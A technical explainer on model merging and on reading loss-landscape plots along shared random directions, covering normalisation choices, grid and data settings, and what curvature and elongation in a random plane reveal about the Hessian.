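# Loss-landscape slices along shared random directions: what they show about merged models

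## Merged models and the loss plots used to compare them

A neural network computes its output from an input and a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights step by step to lower the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are on a body of data. Model merging computes the weights of a new network from those of two or more trained networks, usually by some form of averaging. The new network is called the merged model, and the original networks are its parent models.

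Researchers who propose a new merging method have to argue that it beats the old ones. They rely mainly on benchmark scores, but some also plot contours of the loss around each model on a two-dimensional slice through weight space. The slice runs along two random directions, which are the same for every model. If the contours around one merged model look rounder or smoother than those around another, the researchers may treat this as a sign that it is the better merge.

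### A network with two weights

Suppose a network had only two weights, x and y, and its loss were

L = ½(100x² + y²).

Each pair (x, y) is one full setting of the network, so the plane of all pairs is the network's parameter space. The loss forms a bowl over this plane, with its lowest point at (0, 0), where the loss is 0. A network with a billion weights has a parameter space of a billion dimensions, but the same terms apply.

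The gradient lists the slope for each weight, here (100x, y). It points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and training moves the weights the opposite way. The Hessian, H, is the matrix of second derivatives, which measure how fast the slopes change. Here it has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Its eigenvalues, 100 and 1, are the curvatures along its principal directions, which in this example are the x and y axes.

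A step of 0.1 along x from the bottom of the bowl raises the loss by 0.5, while the same step along y raises it by 0.005. Sharpness is how quickly the loss rises, so this bowl is sharp along x and flat along y. Measuring its sharpness with a single number requires choosing a rule for combining the two directions.

This section defines the basin around a minimum as the set of points whose loss exceeds the minimum's by less than some chosen ε, following *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026). With ε = 1, the basin of this bowl is a thin ellipse that reaches about 0.14 from the centre along x and 1.41 along y. *Deep Model Merging* (Khan, Nief and colleagues, 2024) instead defines a basin as the minimum together with the locally convex region around it (roughly, the region where the surface curves upwards in every direction). By that definition, this bowl's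 basin is the whole plane.

Suppose two trained models are on the bowl, one at (0.1, 1) and the other at (−0.1, −1). Each has loss ½(1 + 1) = 1. Their average is (0, 0), with loss 0, which is better than either parent because the parents are on opposite sides of the minimum. If the second parent were at (0.1, −1) instead, its loss would still be 1, but the average would be (0.1, 0), with loss 0.5.

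Averaging two good models can also produce a bad one. Goodfellow, Vinyals and Saxe (2014), in *Qualitatively characterizing neural network optimization problems*, discuss another two-weight loss, (1 − w₁w₂)², which is zero wherever the two weights multiply to 1. The models (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both have zero loss, but their average, (0, 0), has loss 1. The loss barrier between two models is how far the loss on the straight line between them rises above the level interpolated from its ends, and here it is 1. The two models compute the same function with weights of opposite sign, so the weights cancel when averaged and the resulting network always outputs zero.

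### How to merge, and why people do it

The simplest merge of k models with weights θ₁ to θₖ is the plain average:

θ_merged = (θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θₖ) / k.

Averaging weights only makes sense if the parents have the same architecture, and in practice they usually need a common ancestor. Most merging starts from one pre-trained model and several copies of it, each fine-tuned on narrower data. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) observed in *Model soups* that such copies often appear to lie in a single basin of low error, which is why their average tends to have low error too, unlike the average of (1, 1) and (−1, −1).

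The best of 72 copies of CLIP, a model of images and text, fine-tuned on the ImageNet image-classification task with different training settings, reached 80.38% accuracy. Averaging the weights of all 72 gave a model with 79.97% accuracy. A "greedy" average, which adds models one at a time and keeps each only if accuracy on held-out data does not fall, reached 81.03%. The choice of which models to average therefore affects accuracy, even when all of them are fine-tuned from the same model.

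A second family of methods lets the mixture vary through the network. If Aₗ and Bₗ are the weights of the two parents in layer l, layer-wise mixing sets

Mₗ = λₗAₗ + (1 − λₗ)Bₗ,

with a coefficient λₗ between 0 and 1 for each layer. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity-Aware Evolution for Model Merging*, use this form. With every λₗ at ½ it reduces to the plain average of two models.

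Task arithmetic works with differences. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, subtract the pre-trained weights θ₀ from those of each fine-tuned model. This gives a displacement, Δᵢ = θᵢ − θ₀, which they call a task vector. Adding several displacements to the base model, scaled by a coefficient λ, gives

θ_merged = θ₀ + λ(Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₖ).

With λ = 1/k this is again the plain average. The two-weight bowl shows how much the choice of λ can matter. If the base model is at (0.2, 0), where the loss is 2, and the original parents stay at (0.1, 1) and (−0.1, −1), the displacements are (−0.1, 1) and (−0.3, −1), which add up to (−0.4, 0). With λ = ½ the merge lands on the minimum. With λ = 1 it overshoots to (−0.2, 0), where the loss is 2, the same as the base model's.

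Real networks are sensitive to λ too. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) merged models for eight image-classification tasks. Task arithmetic did best at λ = 0.3, with an average accuracy of 69.1%. Their method, *AdaMerging*, tunes the coefficients on unlabelled test data and reached 80.1%. Joint training on all eight tasks reached 88.9%, which is 8.8 percentage points higher than AdaMerging.

Models are merged mostly to save compute. A merged model takes no more compute to run than one parent, whereas an ensemble has to run several networks and combine their outputs. Merging also needs little or no further training, and the simpler methods don't need the parents' training data.

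Merging looks even more attractive for large language models, whose developers often train separate specialists and then want a single model. In *Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained specialists in mathematics, science, coding, instruction following and tool use from two language models, with 4 and 8 billion weights. They compared task arithmetic with training one model on the pooled data and with training a single student model to learn from all the specialists. The methods' average scores differed by at most 1.4 points, and merging took only minutes once the specialists were trained.

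The averages hide some large drops in score, though. On IFBench, a test of instruction following, the smaller base model scored 30.3, its specialist 49.0 and the merged model 41.0. On the 2026 AIME mathematics problems, the merged model beat the specialist, 61.6 to 58.4. *Replay, Don't Resample* (2026) describes merging as often suboptimal, so it trains one model on the specialists' logged outputs instead.

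Developers still use merging in production. *Command A* (2025) describes a weighted average of specialists, with the weights found by manual search. Raising one specialist's weight usually helped in its own domain, but the damage in other domains was much harder to predict. In *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026), the developers merged three specialists because joint training kept eroding the model's ability to follow instructions. Merging can also combine checkpoints, the saved states of one network at different points in a single training run. The final base model in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) was a weighted average of recent checkpoints.

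Crisostomi (2026), in *Model Merging*, distinguishes merges of models that share one task from merges of models fine-tuned on different tasks. If the parent models share a task, they can share one loss function, so one loss plot per model is enough. A merge of a mathematics model and a translation model has a loss on each task and needs a plot for each, and a basin that looks round on one plot may look stretched on the other.

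### From lines to random planes

The whole loss surface of the two-weight network can be plotted on a page. With 51 values per axis, the plot takes 2,601 evaluations of the loss, each of which means running the network over a set of data. A third weight would raise the count to 132,651. For a billion weights, the full map would be impractical to compute and impossible to view. Instead, people plot a slice of the surface by choosing one or two directions, holding the network fixed in all the others, and computing the loss on the line or plane that remains.

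Goodfellow and his co-authors popularised one-dimensional loss plots. They took two settings of the weights, θ₀ and θ₁, and plotted the loss at (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁ as α ran from 0 to 1. When θ₀ was the random starting point of training and θ₁ the trained network, the curve was approximately convex, and they concluded that there was no significant obstacle on the straight path from start to solution. When θ₀ and θ₁ were networks trained from different random seeds, the plot showed a barrier of higher loss between them.

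The first of these results did not carry over to larger networks. Frankle (2020), in *Revisiting "Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems"*, repeated the experiment and found the same smooth descent for a small network that classifies handwritten digits. For larger image classifiers, the loss stayed close to its starting value along most of the line. For the largest, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, it stayed there until the line reached the trained network. The 2014 plots were accurate, but a few slices of small networks were not enough to establish a general property of neural networks. Frankle still considered the method a useful qualitative tool.

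In an appendix to the 2014 paper, Goodfellow and colleagues also plotted the loss on a randomly chosen plane through a trained network and found almost no variation. They included the plot as a control, to remind readers that their other slices ran along directions chosen to expose variation. In *An empirical analysis of the optimization of deep network loss surfaces*, Im, Tao and Branson (2016) chose their slices using the points where different training algorithms ended.

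The random plane became a standard figure with Li, Xu and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets*. They put a trained network θ* at the centre, drew two random directions δ and η, and plotted

f(α, β) = L(θ* + αδ + βη).

They credited earlier work for the formula, but thought the earlier plots had missed the more complicated parts of the surface because they covered small regions at low resolution. Their own plots covered large regions in fine detail. They also rescaled each random direction, filter by filter, to match the size of the network's weights, and called this filter normalisation. Without it, they argued, one of two networks that compute the same function can look sharper merely because its weights are smaller. Their best-known pair of pictures shows a 56-layer image classifier with and without skip connections, which are links that carry a signal past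 some of the layers. The plotted surface is a smooth bowl with skip connections and jagged without them.

Papers on model merging also use this method. A merged model has the same architecture as its parents, so a single random draw of δ and η gives shared directions for all of them, and their maps can be placed side by side. Other planes are possible, including one that passes through three models. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) lists several choices and warns that random directions will likely miss the most relevant features.

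### From the picture to a conclusion

Readers of such maps draw two inferences from them, and the two need separate evidence.

A reader might use the shape of a loss plot to predict generalisation, which is how well a network does on data it did not see in training. Li and colleagues reported that, among the networks they plotted, visually flatter minima consistently went with lower test error. If that held in general, a reader could compare two basins and expect the wider one to have the lower test error.

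The other inference is from the shape of the plot to the quality of a merge, and it has two versions. Song and Zheng claim that if the parent models lie in flat regions, their average is more likely to stay where the loss is low. Someone could make this prediction before merging. Zhang and colleagues suggest, as an intuitive explanation, that the merged model scores better because its basin is more symmetric and isotropic (equally curved in all directions). This is an interpretation of the result, and it could be false even if Song and Zheng's claim were true.

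The two-weight bowl is a hard case for the second version. Its Hessian is the same at every point, so maps centred on either parent or on any merge of them show the same ellipses, ten times as long as they are wide, in different positions. The merge with loss 0 and the merge with loss 0.5 therefore have basins of identical shape, and someone judging by roundness would mark both down equally. The height of the surface at the centre of each map does separate them, but that height is the merged model's loss, which can be measured without a map. In real networks the curvature changes from place to place, so the shape of a basin could carry information that it cannot carry in the bowl.

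## Drawing the surface: directions, scale, grid and data

Whoever draws a loss map makes several choices that change how wide or round the basin looks. A reader who doesn't know those choices can't separate a property of the model from a property of the drawing. The procedure itself is short:

```
fix one set of examples for each task, a seed, a range r
and an odd number p of grid points per axis

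for each model θ:
    restart the random generator from the seed
    d1, d2 = Gaussian noise, one number per weight
    set d1, d2 to zero for biases and normalisation parameters
    δ = rescale(d1, reference weights)
    η = rescale(d2, reference weights)
    for α in p equal steps from -r to r:
        for β in p equal steps from -r to r:
            w = θ + αδ + βη
            for each task t:
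                loss[θ, t, α, β] = L_t(w)

draw all the maps with the same axes and the same colour scale
```

### The centre and the two directions

Each map is centred on its own model θ, so each model has its own plane. If two maps use the same directions, they are parallel slices through different places in parameter space, and the merged model will almost never appear on its parents' maps.

Each entry of d1 and d2 is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, which makes every direction in parameter space equally likely. d1 and d2 should also be at right angles and equally long, because otherwise the plot distorts shapes. If the loss surface were a round bowl, for example, two equally long directions 60 degrees apart would turn its circular contours into ellipses 1.7 times as long as they are wide.

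Two random directions in a large network are almost orthogonal. The expected absolute cosine between two Gaussian vectors with n entries is about √(2/(πn)), which is 0.000015 for 3 billion weights. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) therefore don't orthogonalize their two directions in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*. *Layer-wise Adaptive Gradient Norm Penalizing Method for Efficient and Accurate Deep Learning* perturbs one layer at a time, and there the 2025 paper's procedure makes the second vector orthogonal to the first. This correction takes very little compute, so there is little reason to skip it.

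Some plots of language models look similar but use directions that are not random. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) builds both directions from gradients of the loss, with two seeds that affect only the scaling. The steepness of such a map is not comparable with that of a map drawn along random directions.

Li and colleagues leave batch-normalisation parameters out of the random directions. The README of their code, as reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, gives a setting that also leaves out biases. A normalisation gain is a single number, often near 1, that multiplies a whole channel. If the random direction were rescaled to each gain as if it were a filter, a gain of 1 would range between 0 and 2 as α runs from −1 to 1, and the value of 0 would switch the channel off.

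### Why raw directions mislead

Raw Gaussian noise has the same size in every network, but the weights can differ in size even between networks that compute the same function.

Many image classifiers use ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Multiplying a ReLU's input by 10 multiplies its output by 10. So multiplying one layer's weights and biases by 10 and dividing the next layer's weights by 10 leaves the network's output unchanged for every input, a property called scale invariance.

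The smallest example has one weight in each layer. Let the output be a·ReLU(wx), and let the loss at x = 1 be ½(output − 1)². The networks (w, a) = (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both output 1 and have zero loss. Adding 0.1 to a raises the first network's output to 1.1 and its loss to 0.005. It raises the second network's output to 2 and its loss to 0.5, a hundred times as much. Adding 0.1 to w instead raises the first network's loss to 0.005 and the second's to only 0.00005. Averaged over random directions, the second network's loss still rises about 50 times as fast for small steps, although the two networks compute the same function.

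Making each step proportional to the weight it changes removes the difference. Raising either a or w by 10% takes the output to 1.1 in both networks.

Batch normalisation widens this freedom by rescaling each filter's output to unit variance over a batch of data. The size of a filter's weights then no longer affects the network's output, so the weights can be rescaled without a compensating change in the next layer.

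### Normalising the directions

In a convolutional network, a filter is the set of weights that produces one feature map. In a fully connected layer, it is the set of weights that feeds one neuron. Here θᵢ denotes the weights of layer i, θᵢⱼ denotes the weights of its j-th filter, and dᵢ and dᵢⱼ are the matching parts of the random draw. The norm ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Li and colleagues compare three treatments.

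With no normalisation, the draw goes in unchanged:

δ = d.

Layer-wise normalisation gives each layer of the direction the norm of that layer in the model:

δᵢ = (dᵢ / ‖dᵢ‖) · ‖θᵢ‖.

Filter normalisation does this for every filter:

δᵢⱼ = (dᵢⱼ / ‖dᵢⱼ‖) · ‖θᵢⱼ‖.

In both rescaled versions, δ and η have the same norm, and a coefficient of 1 gives a perturbation as large as the weights. The versions differ in how they spread noise within a layer. If a layer has two filters with the same number of weights, one with norm 3 and the other with norm 0.3, layer-wise normalisation gives each filter noise with a norm of about 2.1. That is 0.7 times the larger filter's norm and 7 times the smaller's. Filter normalisation gives them noise with norms of 3 and 0.3 respectively.

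Papers use this name for different calculations. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) multiplies the noise by the filter's norm without first dividing it by its own norm. A filter with m weights then gets about √m times as much noise as under the formula above, which is 3 times for a 3 by 3 filter and 64 times for a neuron with 4,096 inputs. *Visualizing, Rethinking, and Mining the Loss Landscape of Deep Neural Networks* (Li, Li and Zhan, 2024) sometimes rescales the whole direction to the norm of the whole model. This corrects for one model having larger weights overall, but not for one layer being scaled up and another scaled down to compensate.

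Filter normalisation also misses one kind of rescaling. It fully removes the rescaling of a whole layer, and it suits batch normalisation, where each filter can be rescaled separately. But in a plain ReLU network, multiplying the weights into a single neuron by 10 and dividing the weights out of it by 10 leaves the output unchanged. Filter normalisation can't fully correct for this because the outgoing weights are spread across all the filters of the next layer, one entry in each, and it only rescales whole filters. *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* (Miyagawa, 2026) illustrates the remaining effect in a two-layer ReLU network trained on handwritten digits, comparing a filter-normalised slice with one that removes this freedom entirely.

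Scaling each noise entry by the size of its own weight would close the gap. Some numerical measures of sharpness already do this. *ASAM* (2021) proves that its adaptive sharpness stays the same under any rescaling that leaves the loss unchanged. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023) shows that the element-wise version respects the main rescalings of residual networks and vision transformers, but it remains sensitive to the scale of the final classifier. Scaling up a classifier that already gets every training example right makes it more confident and lowers both its loss and its sharpness. Because this changes the function itself, we should not expect any normalisation of this kind to remove the effect.

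### The VGG-9 experiment

Li and colleagues showed that the scale of the weights can determine which of two solutions looks sharper. They trained VGG-9, a nine-layer image classifier with batch normalisation, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. One run used batches of 128 images and the other used batches of 8,192. They plotted the loss along the straight line through the two solutions. The small-batch solution lay in a wide valley and the large-batch one in a narrow valley, consistent with the common belief that small batches lead to flat minima.

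Repeating the experiment with weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every update, made the large-batch solution look considerably flatter than the small-batch one. The small-batch network still had the lower test error, both without weight decay (7.37% against 11.07%) and with it (6.00% against 10.19%).

The cause was the number of updates, which is much higher with small batches over a fixed number of passes through the data. Without weight decay, the weights kept growing during training, so the small-batch network ended up with larger weights. With weight decay, the extra updates shrank the weights more, and that network ended up with smaller ones. A step of fixed length has less effect on large weights than on small ones, so each plot mainly showed which network had larger weights, even though batch normalisation had made their size irrelevant to what the networks computed.

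When Li and colleagues plotted each solution along filter-normalised random directions, the small-batch solutions looked wider in both settings, though the difference was much subtler than in the first plots.

In an appendix they compared the normalisations on eight solutions, including some trained with the Adam algorithm. Without normalisation, sharpness did not correspond to test error. Layer-wise normalisation improved the match, with one reported exception. Of two Adam solutions trained with batches of 128, the one with weight decay looked flatter but had the higher test error, 7.80% against 7.44%. That gap is 36 images in a test set of 10,000, about what chance could produce between two equally good classifiers. The better argument for filter normalisation in this network is that batch normalisation lets each filter change size separately, which layer-wise rescaling can't undo.

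### Normalisation in transformers

Transformers, the networks behind language models, also allow exact rescalings. Each head in an attention layer compares a query vector with a set of key vectors, and only the product of query and key affects the result. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, uses the fact that multiplying a head's query weights by c and dividing its key weights by c leaves every output unchanged. The slopes of the loss in those weights change by factors of 1/c and c, and the curvatures by 1/c² and c². A head's value and output weights can be rescaled in the same way. So can each channel of the up and down projections, two of the weight matrices in the feed-forward part of Llama-style models.

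In ordinary models the imbalance seems modest. Kim examined eight public checkpoints and could balance the paired matrices with factors between 0.837 and 1.077. But some methods of quantisation, which stores weights in fewer bits, deliberately move scale from one matrix to another, so comparing a model processed this way with an unprocessed one needs more care.

The usual adaptation is to normalise by layer, as Peng and colleagues do for Llama, Mistral and Vicuna models with 7 or 8 billion weights. "Layer" is ambiguous here because one transformer block holds several weight matrices. Rescaling the whole block would leave the query–key trade in place, but rescaling each matrix separately removes it if all heads trade by the same factor. *Decoupled Generative Modeling for Human-Object Interaction Synthesis* (2025) normalises each tensor separately. Using one filter per neuron also handles heads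 that trade query–key scale by different factors. It can't handle such differences in the output and down projections, where each neuron draws on all the heads or channels at once.

According to *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025), attention heads allow more than rescaling: a head's value weights can undergo any invertible change of basis without changing the head's output, as long as its output weights undergo the inverse. This mixes the head's internal coordinates and can change the norm of every neuron's weights, and matching norms does not undo it. Kim notes the same freedom in LoRA, a fine-tuning method that stores the change to a weight matrix as a product BA of two thin matrices, because many different pairs give the same product. For LoRA models, it is safer to multiply out BA, add it to the base weights and perturb the full matrix than to perturb the factors.

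*Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses no normalisation. Its coefficients are in the thousandths, because a coefficient of 1 would add noise of standard deviation 1 to every weight. The coding score of a 7-billion-weight Qwen model stays near 0.88 up to a coefficient of 0.001 and reaches 0 by 0.006. Peng and colleagues' axes run to 0.5, which under their normalisation is half the norm of the weights, so interpreting either paper's coefficients requires knowing how its directions were scaled.

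### What "shared" fixes

If two maps use different random directions, a difference between the maps could be due to the directions rather than the models. Using the same directions for both makes the comparison paired. If one of these directions happens to have a large component along a direction that is steep for both models, that component is present in both maps.

A seed reproduces the same directions for each model only if the software generates the noise in the same order and numerical format. It is safer to save the directions to a file, as Li and colleagues' code does.

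The seed fixes d, but the map uses δ, the rescaled d. If each model's own weights set the scale, the part of d that belongs to a given filter gets a different length in each model, so δ as a whole points in a different direction for each model. The alternative is to take the norms from one reference model, such as the base model or a parent, and use the resulting δ and η for all models. Every model then takes the same steps, but a step that is 10% of one model's weights may be 15% of another's.

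For a base model and its fine-tuned copies, the choice hardly matters, since fine-tuning usually changes the weights little compared with their size. Pruning is different because it sets a share of the weights, usually the smallest, to zero. Zhang and colleagues prune and merge in cycles, with pruning rates between 10% and 60% by default and between 5% and 90% in their best-scoring configuration. Later merges make some of the pruned weights nonzero again, so the final model may have fewer zeros than these rates suggest.

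Suppose the weights of a filter follow a bell curve around zero. Removing the smallest 60% reduces the filter's norm to 0.93 of its original value, and removing the smallest 90% reduces it to 0.66. Near a minimum the loss rises with the square of the step, so pruning affects the map more than the norm. The table shows a filter after 90% pruning, with the unpruned parent set to 1.

| Weights that set the scale | Step length | Rise in loss if both models have the same Hessian | Rise in loss if only relative changes matter |
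|---|---|---|---|
| Each model's own | 0.66 | 0.44 | 1 |
| The parent's, for both | 1 | 1 | 2.3 |

A pruned model with unchanged curvature looks less than half as steep as its parent under the first convention, while one that is just as robust to proportional changes looks more than twice as steep under the second. Choosing the first convention would therefore make the pruned model look flatter, and readers could not tell which was used from the phrase "shared random directions" because it describes both maps.

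If pruning shrinks every filter by the same factor, the first convention enlarges the basin without changing its roundness. Real pruning removes more from some filters and layers than from others, which changes how much each contributes to δ and η and can make the contours rounder or more elongated. If pruning empties a whole filter, its norm becomes zero, so a map scaled by the model's own weights never perturbs it, while the parent's map does.

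All the normalisations above add noise to the pruned weights as well as the remaining ones, so every point away from the centre is a dense network. Scaling each entry of the direction by its corresponding weight, or masking out the pruned weights, would keep the zeros at zero, but the pruned model would then move in far fewer dimensions than its parent. For a pruned model, it is sensible to draw the maps both with the zeros perturbed and with them fixed, and to report the layer norms. If the basin that appears wider changes between the two pairs of maps, the difference in width depends on the scaling convention.

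Even when models are compared along the same random directions, another draw might rank them differently. For VGG-9, Li and colleagues plotted ten random directions per solution, and the curves had very similar shapes. Repeated two-dimensional maps of a 56-layer network without skip connections differed visibly, though all were jagged. Peng and colleagues averaged a safety score along random directions and found that the average over three directions was close to the average over eight. Checking a small difference in roundness between two maps therefore requires at least three repeats with different directions.

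### The grid and its range

Li and colleagues' code defaults to 51 points per axis on the range from −1 to 1, and they used 251 per axis for their most detailed surface. An odd number of evenly spaced points puts one at the centre, which provides a check because the loss there must equal the model's known loss on the same data. The range should also be symmetric if opposite points will be compared. The layer-by-layer plots in *Layer-wise Adaptive Gradient Norm Penalizing Method for Efficient and Accurate Deep Learning* run from −20 to 19, so the points at −20 have no opposite points.

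With normalised directions, the perturbation at the edge of the default range is as large as the model's own weights. Peng and colleagues stop at 0.5 because the language models they tested were completely broken beyond it. The loss of random guessing is a useful reference point. For C equally likely classes it is log C, or 4.6 for 100 classes. Li, Li and Zhan mark this level on their plots and find that, in trained networks, chaotic stretches of the surface lie almost entirely above it. If a map extends far past that level, most of its area shows networks that no longer work.

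The spacing between grid points also matters. When Li, Li and Zhan made the range four times as wide but kept the same number of points, the plotted surface of a 56-layer network without skip connections looked smooth instead of chaotic. They suggest that the longer steps skipped the fluctuations. A smooth basin on a coarse grid is therefore weak evidence that the surface itself is smooth.

### The data

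Every point on every map for a task should use the same examples. If each point used a fresh batch of 100, and the losses of single examples had a standard deviation of 1, the surface would have random bumps of about 0.1. *Decoupled Generative Modeling for Human-Object Interaction Synthesis* fixes one batch to avoid this noise. The surface from a small fixed batch can still differ from that of the full data, so it is worth checking against a second batch.

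The code plots the training loss by default, without the random cropping and flipping often used in training. Training loss suits studies of optimisation because it is what the training algorithm lowers, but held-out data is more relevant to claims about generalisation. Merging adds a third set of data, the examples that the merging method used to choose its mixture. Zhang and colleagues sample theirs from the training sets of GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and MMLU-ProX (multilingual questions). A map drawn on those examples would favour the merged model over a parent that was not selected using them.

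For language models, the prompt format is part of the data. Peng and colleagues tested a Llama-2 base model and its chat version with and without the chat template, since the template alone changed the base model's score. The choice of metric also affects the surface's shape, because scoring answers as right or wrong gives the basin a flat floor that does not appear when likelihood is plotted.

Plotting the surface for a network with batch normalisation also requires deciding whether to recompute its stored statistics. These are running averages of the mean and variance of its internal signals, and they no longer fit once the weights move. Li and colleagues leave the stored values unchanged on random planes, which measures the network as it would run if only its weights changed. Li, Li and Zhan recompute them for every perturbed network with an extra pass over the data, which measures what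 the new weights could do with corrected statistics. A merged model needs correct statistics at the centre in either case, because averaging its parents' values does not generally produce them. Most language models avoid the problem because their normalisation layers work from the current input and store no averages.

### The colour scale

Separate colour scales can hide differences between models. Chen and colleagues rescale each curve to run from 0 to 1 because benchmarks have different score ranges, and they print raw values for one model in an appendix. On such a scale, a model whose loss rises from 0.5 to 1 looks like one whose loss rises from 0.5 to 5. The six layer plots in the layer-wise paper avoid this problem by all using a loss axis from 0 to 4.5. A logarithmic scale helps when losses span many orders of magnitude, as in one network whose perturbed loss reached 100,000, but it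 changes how steep the walls look.

Even a common scale can mislead if the models have different losses at the centre. Suppose two basins are equally curved, each with loss L₀ + ½r² at distance r from the centre, and L₀ is 0.5 for one and 0.9 for the other. The contour for a loss of 1 has radius 1.0 in the first and 0.45 in the second. The better model's basin looks more than twice as wide only because its centre loss is lower. Plotting the rise in loss above each model's own centre, and printing the centre loss beside the map, shows basin width and centre loss separately.

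### Cost

A 41 by 41 grid has 1,681 points, so three models and two tasks require 10,086 evaluations of the loss. Li and colleagues needed about an hour to evaluate 2,601 points for a small image classifier on four graphics cards of the time, or about 1.4 seconds per point. At 30 seconds per point, which is plausible for a language model evaluated on a few hundred examples, 10,086 evaluations take three and a half days on one machine. The points are independent, so they can be split across several machines.

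Memory is a smaller obstacle. Storing two directions alongside the weights triples the space needed, but a program can keep the directions on disk and load them one matrix at a time. It should compute each perturbed network from the saved θ rather than from the previous grid point, or rounding errors will build up.

If compute is limited, lowering the resolution is usually the best way to save it. Four maps of 21 by 21 points, each using a different draw of random directions, take 1,764 evaluations per model and task, only slightly more than a single 41 by 41 map. Each map is coarser, but together they show how much the surface's appearance depends on the draw. Peng and colleagues reduced the sampling further by computing their safety score along single lines, after finding that lines and planes ranked their models in the same order.

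## What curvature, symmetry and elongation in a random plane measure

Near the centre of a loss map, the slopes along the two directions and three second derivatives determine the contours. When the directions are random, the trace and effective rank of the full Hessian largely predict the second derivatives. A reader can therefore work out what a round or elongated basin implies about the loss surface, and how much of the basin's shape is due to the random choice of directions.

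### The slice Hessian

The map plots f(α, β) = L(θ + αδ + βη). Let g be the gradient of the loss at the model θ, and H the Hessian there. For small steps,

f(α, β) ≈ L(θ) + α·δᵀg + β·ηᵀg + ½(Aα² + 2Bαβ + Cβ²),

where

A = δᵀHδ,  B = δᵀHη,  C = ηᵀHη.

A and C are the second derivatives along δ and η, and B is the mixed one. Together they form a 2 by 2 matrix, the slice Hessian, with A and C on its diagonal and B in the other two places. Its eigenvalues are the two plotted curvatures:

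κ₊, κ₋ = ½(A + C ± √((A − C)² + 4B²)).

If the curvatures κ₊ and κ₋ are both positive, the contours are ellipses whose length is √(κ₊/κ₋) times their width. If they have opposite signs, the map shows a saddle, which rises in one direction and falls in another.

B matters as much as A and C. For the two-weight bowl ½(100x² + y²), directions along the weight axes give A = 100, B = 0 and C = 1. Turning both directions by 45 degrees gives A = C = 50.5 and B = −49.5. The plotted curvatures are still 100 and 1, and the ellipse is still ten times as long as it is wide, but it now lies diagonally in the plot. Someone who compared only the loss profiles along the two turned directions would find them identical and conclude that the basin was round.

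### Average curvature estimates the trace

Suppose the entries of δ and η are independent draws from the standard normal distribution. Such vectors have the same distribution in any set of perpendicular axes, so we can use the Hessian's principal directions as axes. Let λᵢ be the curvature along the i-th principal direction, and let zᵢ and wᵢ be the components of δ and η along it. Then

A = Σ λᵢzᵢ²,  B = Σ λᵢzᵢwᵢ,  C = Σ λᵢwᵢ².

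Each zᵢ² has mean 1 and variance 2, and each product zᵢwᵢ has mean 0 and variance 1. Summing the independent terms gives the following, where ‖H‖²_F is the squared Frobenius norm, the sum of the squared eigenvalues.

| Quantity | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| A and C | tr H | 2‖H‖²_F |
| B | 0 | ‖H‖²_F |

The average curvature of the map, (A + C)/2, therefore estimates the trace. Its variance is ‖H‖²_F, so its typical relative error is 1/√r, where r = (tr H)²/‖H‖²_F is the effective rank. One plane gives the trace to within about 2% if r is 4,000, and to within about 20% if r is 25.

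The plotted curvature is the sum of the eigenvalues rather than their mean because a Gaussian direction in N dimensions has length about √N. Fort and Scherlis (2018), in *The Goldilocks zone*, use directions of length 1 and get a mean curvature of tr H/N and a variance of 2‖H‖²_F/N², so the relative spread is the same.

Given these means, averaging maps over many draws to reduce noise produces a map that approaches L(θ) + ½ tr H·(α² + β²), which has circular contours whatever the Hessian. Averaging is a good way to measure width, but it removes any elongation, so elongation must be computed for each map and then averaged.

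### Elongation depends on effective rank and on the draw

The difference between the two plotted curvatures is √((A − C)² + 4B²). Both A − C and 2B have mean 0 and variance 4‖H‖²_F, and they are uncorrelated. If many eigenvalues contribute, both are close to normally distributed, and the difference has a mean of about 2.5‖H‖_F. Dividing by the average curvature, tr H, gives

typical relative difference ≈ 2.5/√r.

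A network with a million weights might have a Hessian with 1,000 eigenvalues of 100 and 999,000 eigenvalues of 0.1. The trace is then 100,000 + 99,900 = 199,900. The squared eigenvalues sum to 10,009,990, almost all of it from the steep directions. The effective rank is 199,900² / 10,009,990, or about 4,000.

The two plotted curvatures then typically differ by about 4%, which makes the contours about 2% longer than they are wide. That difference is too small to see on a printed map, even though the surface is a thousand times as steeply curved in some directions as in others. Each random direction has small components along all 1,000 steep directions, so the total curvature is nearly the same along any two random directions.

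With an effective rank of 25, the two curvatures typically differ by 50% of the average, so they are around 1.25 and 0.75 times the average, a ratio of roughly 1.7.

| Effective rank | Typical difference between the plotted curvatures | Their ratio | Length of contours relative to width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 50% | 1.7 | 1.29 |
| 400 | 13% | 1.13 | 1.06 |
| 4,000 | 4% | 1.04 | 1.02 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.25% | 1.003 | 1.001 |

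A million-weight network with the same curvature in every direction would have an effective rank of a million, and its map would look the same as the one for the Hessian with the thousandfold differences in curvature. A round map therefore shows that the curvature is spread over at least a few hundred directions, but it gives almost no information about whether the surface is isotropic.

At the other extreme, suppose a single eigenvalue λ accounts for all the curvature. Then A = λz², B = λzw and C = λw², so AC = B² and κ₋ is 0. Every random plane shows a straight trench. Strongly elongated contours are therefore evidence that a few directions dominate the curvature, because they are unlikely otherwise.

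When the Hessian's effective rank is low, the curvature ratio depends strongly on which random plane through the model is drawn. For a Hessian with 25 equal eigenvalues and all the others zero, the ratio's distribution has an exact formula, which gives a ratio above 2 for about a quarter of random planes and below 1.2 for about a tenth.

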